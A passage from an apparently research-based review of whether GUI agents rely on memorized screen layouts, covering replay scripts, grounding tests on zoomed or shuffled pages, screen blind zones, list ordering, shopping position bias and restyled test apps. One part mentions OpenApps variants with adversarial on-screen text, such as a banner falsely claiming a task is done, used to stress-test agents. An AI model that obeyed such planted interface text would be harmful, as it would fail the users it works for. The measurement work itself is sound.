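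*Reuse, Rewrite, or Reject* (Bai, Zhang and Feng, 2026), a study on real phones, found a smaller effect. Across five agents, replay alone succeeded in 44% to 54% of cases when a requested value changed, and in 49% to 60% when the state of the phone had changed, for example because a goal was already met. The tasks and recordings differ from those in *DeltaReplay*, so the figures are only loosely comparable. The study lists layout changes as a separate obstacle to replay but did not measure their effect.

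The closest later test on OSWorld, *EchoPath* (Zhao, Shanmugham and colleagues, 2026), did change where things were on the screen, by recording successful runs at a resolution of 1920 × 1080 and repeating them at 1600 × 900. Its software stores a small picture of each click's target, looks for it in the current screenshot, and clicks on the match. If it finds none, it can call on the agent for help. With OpenAI's Codex as the agent, the system completed 145 of 159 tasks, or 91%.

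That score is not comparable to the blind script's 71.1%, because the system already had a successful recording for each of the 159 tasks and could fall back on an agent. Zhao and colleagues also did not run a blind version at the new resolution, so it is unknown how well the old coordinates would have worked. The test does show that a recording can still work after its target moves, if the software looks for the target. However, the system relies on the target's remembered appearance instead of its position, and the team expects trouble when an update rearranges a toolbar or the interface changes language.

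As of early October 2026, no other team appears to have published a repeat of Meta's blind test on OSWorld.

### Whether frontier models pass tests from memory

The replay experiment shows that an agent can pass a fixed benchmark from memory, but not that Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3 Pro did so. The script had successful recordings of the same tasks it was tested on. A model could have learned similar sequences only if its training had included successful runs of those tasks or enough practice on the same screens. D'Oro and colleagues warn that such exposure may have raised scores on static benchmarks, but they present no evidence that it happened with these models.

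Two of the results count against the idea that the models work like the script. On DigiWorld, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 45.7% of tasks, while the script built from its runs completed 6.9%. Repeating an earlier run would rarely have worked there, so most of Claude's successes must have involved adapting to the screen or the request. The other result is the script's lead on MobileWorld. If the formula explains that lead, it came from tasks that Gemini 3 Pro completed on some attempts and failed on others, whereas a model that repeated one working sequence would have completed them every time.

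Neither result rules out partial reliance on layout. A model might read the screen on an unfamiliar app and still use remembered positions on a familiar one. It might also remember only where a menu is and work out the rest. The script can't help detect this because it can't read the screen, so it represents only complete reliance on layout.

Researchers met the same problem earlier with Atari games. The Arcade Learning Environment, a widely used set of these games for testing learning programs, originally responded to the same actions in the same way every time. To show the weakness of this design, *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) compared established learning methods on five games with the Brute, an algorithm that exploits the fixed responses by memorizing sequences of actions.

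The paper's remedy was "sticky actions". At each step, the game has a set probability of repeating the player's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. If that probability is 10%, a sequence of 20 actions in which each differs from the last has only a 12% chance of running as planned. A player that watches the screen can correct for a repeated action, but one replaying a memorized sequence continues from the wrong position. DigiWorld has the same purpose, but it varies the situation at the start of a task, not the effects of actions.

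*Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for this kind of research, compared two learning methods, Rainbow and DQN, with sticky actions on and off. Scores typically fell when sticky actions were on, though Rainbow's improved on Space Invaders. Rainbow stayed ahead of DQN, and both still learned to play, so evidently neither needed a perfectly predictable game. But the programs trained with sticky actions had to learn under those conditions, so their scores do not show how much the programs trained without sticky actions had memorized. Claude's score on DigiWorld leaves the same uncertainty about OSWorld. It shows that the model can adapt when the situation varies, but not how much it adapts when the situation is always the same.

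## Tests on single screenshots

When an agent fails a task, the cause is often unclear. If it never changes the delivery date, it may have misread the request, planned badly or missed a button at any of a dozen steps. Some researchers therefore test a single click. They give the model one screenshot and an instruction such as "Click on 'Change date'", and count a hit if the point it returns lies inside the button. There are no earlier steps to go wrong, so every miss is a grounding error, meaning that the model failed to locate the button.

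Tests on single screenshots can detect whether an agent relies on an element's position or appearance, but not whether it relies on a remembered sequence of steps. They also give the agent no chance to notice that a click did nothing and try again, as it could in a real run.

### Four screenshots of the same page

Wang and colleagues built GUI-Perturbed from 390 steps in Mind2Web's archived pages. They opened each page in a browser and took four screenshots: one of the unchanged page, one at 70% zoom, one with font sizes cut by a fifth (but never below 11 pixels), and one with the buttons in random order and a new visual style. Reviewers kept a step only if all four screenshots had a correctly marked target, a reasonably realistic page and an instruction that fitted only one element, so broken tasks are unlikely to explain much of the results.

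Each screenshot had a direct instruction, which named the target ("Click on 'Submit' button"), and a relational instruction, which described where the target was ("Click on the button above 'Email'"). The models answered each instruction with and without writing out their reasoning first, so each change to the page produced four comparisons per model.

The three models have seven billion parameters each. Qwen2.5-VL is the general-purpose model from which the other two derive. UI-TARS-1.5 adds training on millions of interface elements and on recorded actions, and GTA1 adds reinforcement learning that rewards clicks inside the target. The table gives the net change in accuracy in percentage points, followed by the flip rate in brackets. A positive change means accuracy fell.

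| Change to the page | Instruction | Qwen2.5-VL | UI-TARS-1.5 | GTA1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% zoom | Direct | 3.3 (13.1%) | 6.2 (13.1%) | 3.6 (10.3%) |
| 70% zoom | Relational | 4.9 (16.4%) | 5.4 (18.7%) | 7.9 (21.5%) |
| Shuffled and restyled | Direct | 2.8 (8.7%) | 2.4 (11.2%) | 1.3 (9.7%) |
| Shuffled and restyled | Relational | 0.1 (19.1%) | 1.0 (19.2%) | −0.3 (21.5%) |
| Smaller text | Direct | 0.1 (7.8%) | −0.8 (6.9%) | 0.4 (4.2%) |
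| Smaller text | Relational | 2.8 (14.4%) | 0.0 (14.1%) | 1.8 (16.7%) |

Zooming out lowered accuracy by about 3 to 8 points, and the drop was statistically significant in 9 of the 12 comparisons. In total, 485 hits became misses and 241 misses became hits. Smaller text had no significant effect in any comparison.

Shuffling and restyling had a significant effect in only one of the 12 comparisons, Qwen2.5-VL with direct instructions (p < 0.01). In 12 independent tests, chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low about 11% of the time. Adding up all 12 comparisons gives a McNemar's statistic of 4.8, above the usual threshold for significance, but this overstates the evidence because every comparison uses the same 390 steps. A real fall of about one point is possible.

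The flip rates are much higher than the net changes. Shuffling and restyling changed 9% to 11% of outcomes with direct instructions and 19% to 22% with relational ones. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of instability, but they do not report how many outcomes change when a model sees the same unchanged page twice. The smaller text offers a rough comparison, since it barely affected accuracy yet flipped 4% to 8% of direct outcomes and 14% to 17% of relational ones. Shuffling flipped only about 1 to 6 percentage points more. Many of the flips may therefore be borderline clicks that almost any change to the image could turn from a hit to a miss or the reverse.

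Another weakness of the relational comparisons is that the instruction can change along with the layout. The software picks the landmark after changing the page, so if shuffling puts a different element next to the target, "the button above 'Email'" might become "the button to the left of 'Phone'". The direct instructions keep the same wording, so they are better evidence about layout.

### A larger fall from changing the instruction

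Rewording the request reduced accuracy more than anything else the study tested. On unchanged pages, switching from direct to relational instructions lowered GTA1's accuracy from 92.8% to 65.8%, Qwen2.5-VL's from 86.9% to 45.0%, and UI-TARS-1.5's from 91.0% to 35.0%.

These falls of 27 to 56 points are not evidence that models rely on memorized layouts, because the page was the same in both cases. To follow a relational instruction, a model has to find the landmark, look in the right direction and choose the correct element there. A model that read every page afresh but confused left with right would also do badly. In one of the paper's examples, a model correctly named the link to the left of "Side effects" and then clicked a link to its right.

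When UI-TARS-1.5 wrote out its reasoning first, its score fell by 48.7 points instead of 63.3. The screenshot was the same in both cases, so some of the difficulty evidently came from interpreting the instruction.

### Whether the models clicked on old positions

Wang and colleagues attribute the zoom result to the model having "memorized a position rather than learned a function". They report that models clicked on whatever now occupied the target's old position, but they give no count or example of such clicks. Their list of eight failure types has no separate category for them. The closest is "visual confusion", in which shape, color or position misleads the model, and their example is a pale button mistaken for a search box.

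A count of the misses that land on the old position would also need a baseline, because some would land there by chance. Researchers could compare that count with the number of misses that land in boxes of the same size elsewhere on the page.

Without that count, the zoom result has at least two plausible explanations. Suppose the "Change date" button measures 100 × 40 pixels and is centered at (1000, 600). If the page shrinks toward its top left corner, 70% zoom moves the center to (700, 420) and reduces the button to 70 × 28 pixels, about half its former area. A model that relied on memorized coordinates would miss, but a model that identified the right area might also miss if it could not click precisely enough to hit the smaller button.

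The results on shuffled pages are some evidence against memory as the main cause. Shuffling moves buttons without systematically shrinking them, so it should hurt a model that relies on old positions about as much as zooming does. With direct instructions, shuffling lowered scores by 1.3 to 2.8 points, compared with 3.3 to 6.2 for zooming. But the paper does not report how many of the 390 targets moved, and if most stayed in place, shuffling was a weak test of memory.

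The team tested only 70% zoom. Zooming in would better distinguish the explanations because it moves elements and enlarges them. A model that relied on old coordinates should do worse, while one that struggled with small targets should do better.

### Small and blurred targets

Losing visual detail can also cause large falls in accuracy, even when the layout stays the same. In *On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks*, Zhao, Chen and Wang (2025) reduced the resolution of screenshots from phones, desktops and websites. At the lowest resolution, about 200,000 pixels per image (equivalent to 448 × 448), accuracy fell from 82.3% to 44.9% for OS-Atlas-Base-7B and from 86.8% to 70.2% for UGround-V1. Both models are trained to locate interface elements.

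Every element kept its relative place on the screen, so the change would not have affected a model that relied only on remembered positions. But the reduction was much harsher than a 70% zoom. It would remove about 90% of the pixels in a 1920 × 1080 screenshot, whereas the zoom removes about half of a target's area. The experiment shows that lost detail can cause a drop like the one in GUI-Perturbed, but not that it caused that drop.

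Blurring mattered less. In tests of blurring, random noise, color changes and contrast changes at ordinary resolution, the largest fall was 5.3 points, for OS-Atlas-Base-7B on blurred images.

In *ScaleDiag*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran the opposite experiment, cropping screenshots around the correct element so that it filled more of the picture. They tested models of up to 32 billion parameters on five benchmarks. Suitable crops turned 24.1% of the misses on full screenshots into hits and only 1.3% of the hits into misses. Among the misses that cropping fixed, the median target filled 0.32% of the cropped view when the model first hit it, equivalent to a square about 80 pixels wide on a 1920 × 1080 screen.

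These figures are consistent with models missing small targets because they cannot resolve them. But the 24.1% cannot be attributed to the target's larger size alone, because cropping also removes competing elements and usually puts the target near the middle of the image, where even a rough guess is more likely to hit it.

### Moving a target without changing its size

In *ScreenHaystack*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) kept the target's size fixed and changed only its position. They pasted one of three small icons into ten large screenshots, placed it in each cell of a 40 × 40 grid, and asked the model to click on it. This gave 48,000 trials per model. All five models had "blind zones", parts of the screen where they missed much more often, but the zones differed between models. UI-TARS-1.5 and GTA1, two of the models in GUI-Perturbed, were weak toward the right side of the screen, while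 Qwen3-VL-32B had a weak band near the middle.

The team then tested the zones on ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of screenshots from professional software. They treated the worst fifth of the grid cells as each model's blind zone and slid the screenshots horizontally or vertically, so that whatever left one edge reappeared at the opposite edge. Moving targets into a blind zone lowered accuracy by 17.6 points on average, and moving them out raised it by 8.1. When the target didn't cross the zone's boundary, sliding changed accuracy by less than one point on average, so sliding alone doesn't explain the larger changes.

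Moving targets into the blind zone lowered the scores of the two models that the studies share, by 30.2 points for GTA1 and 28.8 for UI-TARS-1.5. The same regions were weak across different backgrounds and icons, so the drop doesn't mean that the models returned to old positions. A model can fail after a redesign simply because a button has moved to a part of the screen where the model clicks badly. In a perturbation test that moves buttons in only one direction, this could look like reliance on the old layout.

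Blind zones are unlikely to explain the zoom result. If zooming out moves elements up and to the left, it moves them away from the right side of the screen, where UI-TARS-1.5 and GTA1 were weakest. Target size is a more plausible alternative to memory. While choosing an icon size, Li and colleagues found that UI-TARS-1.5 missed very small icons all over the screen. They also warn that a model that cannot make out an icon may repeatedly return the same default coordinates. On a zoomed page, these default clicks could look like memory if they landed near the target's old position.

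The zones may still come partly from training. Interface data contains many menus and toolbars along the edges of the screen and fewer targets elsewhere. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on artificial examples with no targets in one region, then tested it across the whole screen. It scored 77.4%, compared with about 95% when the gap affected only the horizontal or only the vertical coordinate. This is a learned dependence on where targets usually appear across the training data, not on the layout of a particular site.

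### Larger models and other kinds of question

Wang and colleagues did not test any frontier commercial models, and no published study appears to have repeated their zoom and shuffling comparison on one. Several studies have tested such models on single screenshots in other ways.

Of the single-screenshot tests, WebRRSBench, which Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) describe in *Benchmarking MLLM-based Web Understanding*, comes closest to changing the layout. They deleted, inserted or moved parts of a page's DOM and asked 11 models, including GPT-5, to summarize the page's main purpose before and after. They scored each summary by how closely its words matched a reference description, giving more weight to rarer words. Scores fell by between 0.3 points for GPT-5 (from 18.5 to 18.2) and 7.5 points for Qwen-VL-Plus (from 49.6 to 42.1).

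These results provide little evidence about clicking. A model can recognize a page as a shoe shop wherever the "Buy" button is. The team also deliberately left the main button in place, so a model that relied entirely on the button's original position would have hit it in both versions. The scoring is also in doubt. GPT-5 was among the strongest models on most of the benchmark's other tasks, so its low score here may be due more to its choice of words than to its understanding of the page.

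WebRRSBench also has a color test that is closer to choosing an action, in which the model names the most important button on a page before and after a color change. GPT-5's accuracy was 72.6% on the original pages. It fell to 66.5% when the team recolored 10% to 30% of the buttons, to 54.9% when they recolored all of them, and to 47.3% on a low-contrast version of the page. The buttons did not move, so remembered positions cannot explain the drops. But designers often use color to mark the main button, and random colors can remove that clue for people too. The published procedure for the low-contrast version also removes some labels and turns about a quarter of the buttons into icons, so lower contrast may not be the only cause of that drop.

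Jahin and Parvez (2026), in *GUI-Primitives*, tested 19 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5, on relational instructions. Each pair of questions uses one screenshot and changes the relation, for example from "left of" to "right of", so that the correct answer moves from one element to another. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 31.3% of clicks inside the target, and GPT-5 reached 26.5%. The models rarely clicked the wrong element of the two. Depending on the type of relation, 60% to 92% of clicks landed on neither. With numbered marks on the two candidates, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 30% to 87%, which suggests that it could usually work out which element was meant but could not place the click on it.

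The overall *GUI-Primitives* scores may understate how well models handle real software. Every model scored close to zero on the real screenshots from the UI-Vision dataset. But open models hit 24% to 54% of targets on a UI-Vision benchmark in the *ScaleDiag* tests by Liu and colleagues. The difference may come from the particular elements in *GUI-Primitives* or from how its software converts coordinates.

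Relational instructions also reduced accuracy less in another test. *GUI-Lens* (2026) describes a system that lets a model zoom in on parts of a screenshot before it clicks. With GPT-5.5, the system's accuracy on UI-Vision was only 7.0 points lower for spatial instructions than for basic ones. UI-TARS-72B-DPO, a larger relative of UI-TARS-1.5, lost more than half of its accuracy in the same comparison. GPT-5.5 used the zooming system, so the gap cannot be attributed to the models alone.

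The most direct evidence about layout in *GUI-Primitives* comes from a control experiment on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The model hit 22.0% of targets with the correct screenshot, 14.8% with a screenshot from a different question about the same type of relation, and 6.5% with a blank image. Jahin and Parvez take these drops as proof that the model uses the image, but it kept two thirds of its score with the wrong screenshot. Software generated 704 of the benchmark's 994 items in a common layout style, so targets probably often appear in similar places, where a model can hit them without seeing the correct page.

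## Moving and reordering what is on the screen

Moving items on a page can affect an agent in two ways. It can cause errors: if a shop moves its "Change date" button, an agent may fail to find it, and clicking anywhere else is wrong because only that button changes the date. It can also change which of several acceptable options the agent picks. For example, an agent looking for "a good kettle" may become more likely to buy one that the shop has moved to the top of its search results, which isn't necessarily a mistake because many kettles would satisfy the customer. Researchers can tell these effects apart only if they know how many acceptable answers each task has.

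### Moved windows on a desktop

In 2024, Xie and colleagues tested whether GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, could still operate desktop programs after their windows changed. They chose 28 OSWorld tasks on which its success rate was 50.79%, compared with 11.77% on the whole benchmark. At the start of each task they moved the window, shrank it to its minimum size, or covered the screen with unrelated programs. They report drops in the success rate of more than 60% and up to 80%. These must be relative to the baseline, which leaves a success rate of roughly 10% to 20%.

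Remembered coordinates are an unlikely cause, because the agent worked from a set-of-marks, in which screen elements carry numbered labels, and answered with those numbers. Two of the three changes also made the tasks longer. The agent had to enlarge a shrunken window or bring a covered one forward before it could start, and it had only 15 steps in total. Xie and colleagues saw agents switch between windows but fail to maximize the one they needed.

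The choice of tasks may have exaggerated the drop, because an agent that succeeded partly by luck tends to do worse on a second attempt. *The Impact of Element Ordering on LM Agent Performance* (Chi, Talwalkar and Donahue, 2024) used only tasks that a GPT-4V agent had already completed. On a second run, the agent completed about 74% of them. If Xie and colleagues calculated the 50.79% from the same runs they used to choose the tasks, some of the drop would have appeared even with the windows untouched. But a similar loss of about 26% would be too small to explain a drop of 60% or more.

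Later tests cover more disturbances. *AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied nine to every OSWorld task, including a new screen resolution, overlapping windows and a minimized program. In its examples, UI-TARS-1.5-7B missed its targets after the resolution changed and worked in the wrong window when several overlapped. The model could have missed because it reused old coordinates or because it converted coordinates badly. The examples do not include a count of clicks on old positions.

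*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested seven agent systems running on newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, with three attempts at each task. Disturbances lowered the share of tasks that an agent completed at least once by between 13.8% and 78.6%, relative to the clean interface. The 42 disturbances include pop-ups and slow loading, so these results don't show how much of the drop came from moving elements on the screen. In GUI-Perturbed, shuffling and restyling the buttons lowered accuracy by less than 3 points when the instruction named the target.

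### Rearranged icons on a phone

People arrange their phone home screens differently, so a phone agent has to handle icons in many places. *B-MoCA* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2024) includes 131 everyday Android tasks, such as setting an alarm, and 45 phone setups, 35 for training and 10 for testing. The setups vary in icon placement, icon size, wallpaper, language and device.

Lee and colleagues gave GPT-4o a text description of each screen and changed one feature of the phone at a time. Moving the icons lowered its success more than changing the display scale or the language did. They explain that the agent then had to search for the apps it needed. For example, when Wikipedia was missing from the home screen, it tapped Walmart's icon. GPT-4o had no demonstrations from these phones in this test, so poor searching explains the drop better than tapping where the icons used to be.

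The team's behavior-cloned agents, in contrast, were trained on the training setups. One takes an image of the screen as input and picks from 385 actions, of which 378 are taps at fixed points on a 14 × 27 grid, so it could memorize which point to tap for each task. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on the training setups but less than 60% on the test setups.

Reliance on memorized layouts would produce a gap like this. But the test setups were also unfamiliar in other ways, and Lee and colleagues saw the agent struggle when the screen looked very different. Their comparison cannot show how much of the gap comes from remembered positions and how much from difficulty with a new appearance.

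Training on more setups helped. On a task that opens the phone's "add a language" page, success on the test setups was 23% after training on 7 setups and 53% after training on 35. This is an example of domain randomization, which varies appearance at random during training so that a model learns to ignore it. The more arrangements an agent practices on, the less often one remembered grid point works. The number of demonstrations may also have mattered, since the full set of 210 equals one for each of six tasks on each of 35 setups, and agents trained on fewer setups may have had fewer demonstrations.

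When GPT-4o had three human demonstrations in its prompt, it also often copied the last action of one, regardless of what was on the screen. The demonstrations raised its average success on six difficult tasks from 41% to 49%, but lowered its success on a Wikipedia task from 30% to 20%. Because the agent was copying from its prompt, this behavior is weak evidence of what it remembered from training.

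### Shuffled lists of elements

Chi and colleagues measured how much the order of an agent's text list matters on VisualWebArena, a benchmark of web tasks that involve images. The agent received a set-of-marks screenshot, which has numbered labels on the page's elements, and a text list of those elements. The list normally follows the DOM, with each element ahead of the elements inside it. They shuffled the list and renumbered the labels to match, but left everything else on the screenshot unchanged. They also tried two orders based on the elements' screen positions.

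| Order of the list | GPT-4V | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B (text only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOM order | 74.1% | 64.0% | 27.8% |
| Random | 37.0% | 37.0% | 20.4% |
| Left to right, top to bottom | 53.7% | 38.9% | 29.6% |
| Nearby elements kept together | 61.1% | 44.4% | 24.1% |

Shuffling the list lowered Gemini's success rate almost as much as deleting all the list's visible text, which left a rate of 35.2%. Shuffling also cut GPT-4V's success rate in half, a fall of 37 points, but another table in the paper gives its score with the random order as 44.4%, which would make the fall 30 points. Most of the scores are multiples of 1/54, so the test probably had 54 tasks, each worth almost 2 points. Llama 3's scores with different orders therefore differ by at most five tasks.

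A shuffled list is harder to use even for an agent that has never seen the page. Suppose a page offers ten kettles, each with an identical "Add to cart" button. In DOM order, each button follows the name of its kettle. After a shuffle, the text no longer shows which button belongs to which kettle, so the agent has to work that out from the numbers on the screenshot.

Chi and colleagues noticed that agents use neighboring entries as clues, and the last row of the table supports this. They produced the order in that row with t-SNE, a technique that can arrange points from a plane along a line while trying to keep neighbors together. This order recovered more than half of GPT-4V's loss, although it would also have given most elements a new place in the list. If GPT-4V had mainly relied on remembered list positions, the new order should have helped much less.

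Order mattered less on OmniACT, a benchmark where agents act on screenshots of programs and websites. The random order scored only 4 to 8 points below the best other order, though the team had no DOM order to compare it with. In *ComponentBench*, GPT-5.4 did slightly better with screenshots and coordinates than with the accessibility tree, so a shuffled list would probably hurt such a model less than it hurt GPT-4V.

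### Which item an agent prefers

In *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied tasks with many acceptable answers. They saved one page each from Amazon, eBay, Booking, Expedia and NPR and asked four agents to find the "BEST" laptop, headphones, hotel or news article. They then changed the appearance or position of the page's first item in 48 ways, without changing its content, and ran each version 50 times.

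All four agents clicked on the item less often when it was last on the page. The table also shows how often each agent named the item in its written reasoning, as judged by another language model.

| Agent | Clicked when first | Clicked when last | Named when first | Named when last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS 7B | 26% | 11% | 56% | 29% |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 36% | 1% | 65% | 15% |
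| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32% | 12% | 55% | 42% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 28% | 3% | 41% | 33% |

The agents had to scroll to see the whole page, so an agent that stopped early never saw the last item. The lower naming rates suggest this happened often. But for every agent, the click rate fell by a larger proportion than the naming rate. GLM-4.1V still named the last item in 33% of runs but clicked on it in only 3%, so failing to scroll cannot fully explain the drop in clicks.

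The item's appearance also affected how often agents clicked on it. Bright backgrounds raised its click rate by an average of 11.7 points. Qwen3-VL clicked on the item in 10% of runs when it was 0.8 times its normal size and in 68% when it was 1.5 times. Blurring the whole item at the strongest setting cut the click rate of OpenAI's agent to 2%, but blurring only the picture usually made little difference. Yu and colleagues conclude that background color, size, position and the clarity of the whole item have strong effects, while fonts, text color and image clarity have minor ones.

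The team's significance tests support only part of this conclusion. Moving the item to last place and blurring the whole item both gave p-values well below the usual 5% threshold. Three of the five text colors also met the threshold, but none of the size changes did. The team ran about 50 tests, and two or three should pass by chance. The evidence that order matters is therefore firmer than the evidence on size or text color.

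Yu and colleagues always moved an item that started in first place. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, instead placed every product at random. Their mock shop shows eight products in two rows of four. For each of eight categories, such as staplers and washing machines, they generated 500 arrangements and also varied the prices, ratings, review counts and badges. The model saw all eight products in one screenshot, so it could not miss any by failing to scroll.

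They analyzed the choices with a conditional logit model, which assigns each product j a utility Uⱼ and estimates its chance of selection as:

P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Uₖ)

The sum runs over the eight products on the page. Each utility adds up effects for the product's row and column, its price, rating, reviews and badges, and a constant for the product itself. Because the arrangements are random, strong products are equally likely to land in any place, so the row and column effects measure position alone. If all eight products were identical, an agent with no preference would choose each 12.5% of the time. The published estimates give these chances instead:

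| Model | Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top | 11% | 27% | 23% | 15% |
| | Bottom | 3% | 8% | 7% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1 | Top | 37% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| | Bottom | 13% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top | 13% | 8% | 20% | 17% |
| | Bottom | 9% | 6% | 14% | 12% |

All three models favor the top row but differ in the columns they favor. With Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, a seller whose product moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double its price without losing sales, but with Gemini the seller could raise it by only about 17%. Strong position effects remained when the models received a text list without images, and telling the models to ignore position barely reduced the effects. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preferred row changed from the bottom to the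 top.

Other experiments show that these preferences depend on the setting. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose almost evenly among three identical businesses in a list of search results, while the much smaller Qwen3-4B chose the third business 57% to 67% of the time. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), models and people chose songs from randomly ordered lists, and most models showed little position bias, less than people did.

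The preference was much stronger in *Advertising to Agents* (2026), where models choose between software tools. When two tools had neutral descriptions, OpenAI's models and DeepSeek picked the first in 80% to 97% of trials, but Claude picked it in only 21%. Order mattered most when the descriptions gave the models no reason to prefer either tool. Similarly, the AI shoppers in *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) took the first option in 56.3% of all trials and in about 65% of trials with weak cues about which product to buy.

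### Telling preference from memory

A preference for the top of a page is different from memory of a particular page. Allouah and colleagues placed the products in their shop at random, so GPT-4.1 could not have found a good one by remembering the arrangement. It may instead have learned a convention from many websites, that good results tend to come first. An agent relying on memory of a page would look for an element in its old place, even if that was at the bottom.

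An agent can also prefer certain positions and still find the right element. When Allouah and colleagues asked for a specified brand or color, or a product within a stated budget, the newest models they tested made almost no errors, even though the products were placed randomly. The same models favored the top row when any product would do. Errors were more common when the best product was only slightly better than the others. In one test, the products were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 higher, and Claude Sonnet 4 missed it in 28.7% of trials. Position may have decided some of those choices.

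Yu and colleagues moved the first item down the page, but this change cannot separate preference from memory. If an agent keeps clicking at the top, it may prefer whatever is there, or it may be returning to where the item used to be.

Researchers could test whether a model relies on memorized layouts by training two copies of it on different versions of a shop. A steel kettle would always be at the top left of the page in copy A's version and at the bottom right in copy B's. The researchers would then move the kettle to the middle of the page and ask both copies to buy it by name.

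| Reason for wrong clicks | Where copy A clicks | Where copy B clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for the top left | Top left | Top left |
| Memory of the training version | Top left | Bottom right |

Copy A's clicks are the same under both explanations, so only copy B's clicks distinguish them. Both copies should also visit an unfamiliar shop with the same grid of products. A general preference would appear there too, but memory of the old shop should have little effect unless the new one looks much like it.

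None of the shopping studies trained a model on one arrangement and then tested it on another. Lee and colleagues trained agents on particular phone setups but did not report how those agents performed when only the icons moved.

Researchers usually can't control a commercial model's training, but they can choose a familiar site where the target has long been in an unpopular position, move the target, and record where the wrong clicks land. Suppose 30% of the wrong clicks in a familiar shop land on the target's old position at the bottom right, compared with 4% on the same spot in an unfamiliar shop with the same grid. A general preference for certain positions or a weakness at clicking in certain parts of the screen could not explain that difference, because either would affect both shops alike.

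## Whole tasks in restyled and disturbed apps and sites

When an agent misreads a button during a whole task, the mistake may only add a step, or the agent may never recover. Tests of single clicks cannot show which happens, so four teams ran complete tasks on altered interfaces. Three of the teams built their own apps or sites, so the models had almost certainly never seen even the original versions. If success falls when one of these apps or sites changes, remembered positions from it cannot be the cause. The agent may have relied on general conventions, or the new version may be harder to see or use.

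### Six apps in eight versions

For OpenApps, Ullrich and colleagues at Meta built a calendar, a messenger, a map, a to-do list, a shop and a code editor. Each app reads its text, colors and data from a settings file, so new versions are easy to make. The 15 tasks are short, such as adding "Buy milk" to the to-do list or forwarding Bob's latest message to Charlie. A run succeeds only if the app's final state matches the intended one, so an agent that makes the right change along with a wrong one fails.

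The eight versions are the default, three with a new appearance (black and white, a dark theme, and a hard-to-read script font), three with extra text, and one in German. The extra text is long, misleading or adversarial, for example a banner claiming that the task is already complete. Seven agents made more than 10,000 runs in total. UI-TARS-1.5 worked from screenshots alone, while the other agents in the table also received the accessibility tree. The figures are average success rates over all 15 tasks.

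| Agent | Default | Black and white | Script font | Dark theme | Long text | Misleading text | Adversarial text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 82% | 84% | 81% | 82% | 79% | 81% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75% | 77% | 76% | 69% | 78% | 75% | 75% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 41% | 42% | 43% | 5% | 19% | 23% | 23% |
| Kimi-VL | 21% | 29% | 23% | 12% | 12% | 7% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 8% | 5% | 3% | 5% | 14% | 23% | 10% |

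Ullrich and colleagues emphasize a larger range for Kimi-VL, from 63% to 4%, which excludes the tasks that the model didn't complete in any version. Over all 15 tasks, the range is 29% to 2%. Excluding tasks multiplies every average by the same factor, so it more than doubles the gap in percentage points but barely changes the ratio of best to worst, which is about 15 to 1 either way.

GPT-4o's averages span only 6 points, and Claude's span 13, including its best result, 82% in German. Chance could produce much of this spread. Judging by how much each model's results varied within the default version, chance alone would spread the averages for eight equally hard versions over about 6 points for GPT-4o and 8 for Claude with ten attempts per task, or about 8 and 11 points with five. The ranges for UI-TARS (38 points) and Kimi-VL (27) are too large for chance to explain.

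Results for single tasks are less reliable. Ullrich and colleagues write that Claude's success at sending a message varied from 75% to 20%, although their table for the message-forwarding task also shows 100% in the version with long text. If the 75% was three successes in four attempts and the 20% was one in five, which is possible, Fisher's exact test for a difference between them gives a p-value of about 0.21. The team also singled out this task because Claude's success varied most on it.

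### The spread within a version and across versions

A benchmark with one version can show how consistent an agent is from run to run, but not how consistent it is from version to version. To compare the two, Ullrich and colleagues score each run of a task as 1 or 0 and take the standard deviation of the scores, first within one version and then over the runs from all versions together. With equal numbers of runs in each version, the overall variance has two parts:

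overall variance = average of pᵥ(1 − pᵥ) + variance of pᵥ across versions

Here pᵥ is the agent's success rate in version v. The first part comes from chance within each version, and the second from differences between versions.

Suppose two agents each complete a task in half of all runs. Agent A succeeds half the time in every version, so its standard deviation is 0.5 both within a version and overall. Agent B always succeeds in four versions and always fails in the other four. Its standard deviation is 0 within any version but 0.5 overall, so a benchmark with only one version would make it look perfectly consistent.

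The overall spread was larger than the spread within a version, and more than twice as large for UI-TARS, Kimi-VL and Qwen2.5-VL. But small numbers of runs exaggerate the ratio of overall spread to within-version spread. Suppose an agent completes a task 90% of the time in every version, so the true standard deviation is 0.30 both within a version and overall. Three runs in one version will often all succeed and give a measured spread of zero, so the measured spread within a version averages only about 0.16. Across all 24 runs from eight versions, it averages about 0.28. The ratio is then about 1.8, even though the agent's success rate is the same in every version.

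With ten runs per version, the same calculation gives a ratio of about 1.25. The team's averages come from three random seeds per task, but some published percentages imply more than ten runs. The ratios for UI-TARS and Kimi-VL probably reflect real differences, since their average success also changed greatly, but the exact ratios mean little.

### A dark theme that failed at one resolution

UI-TARS completed 41% of tasks in the default version and 5% in the dark theme. Ullrich and colleagues suggest low contrast as a possible cause, but their separate comparison of screen resolutions counts against it:

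| Screen resolution | Default | Dark theme |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 × 1080 | 69% | 6% |
| 1280 × 720 | 63% | 61% |
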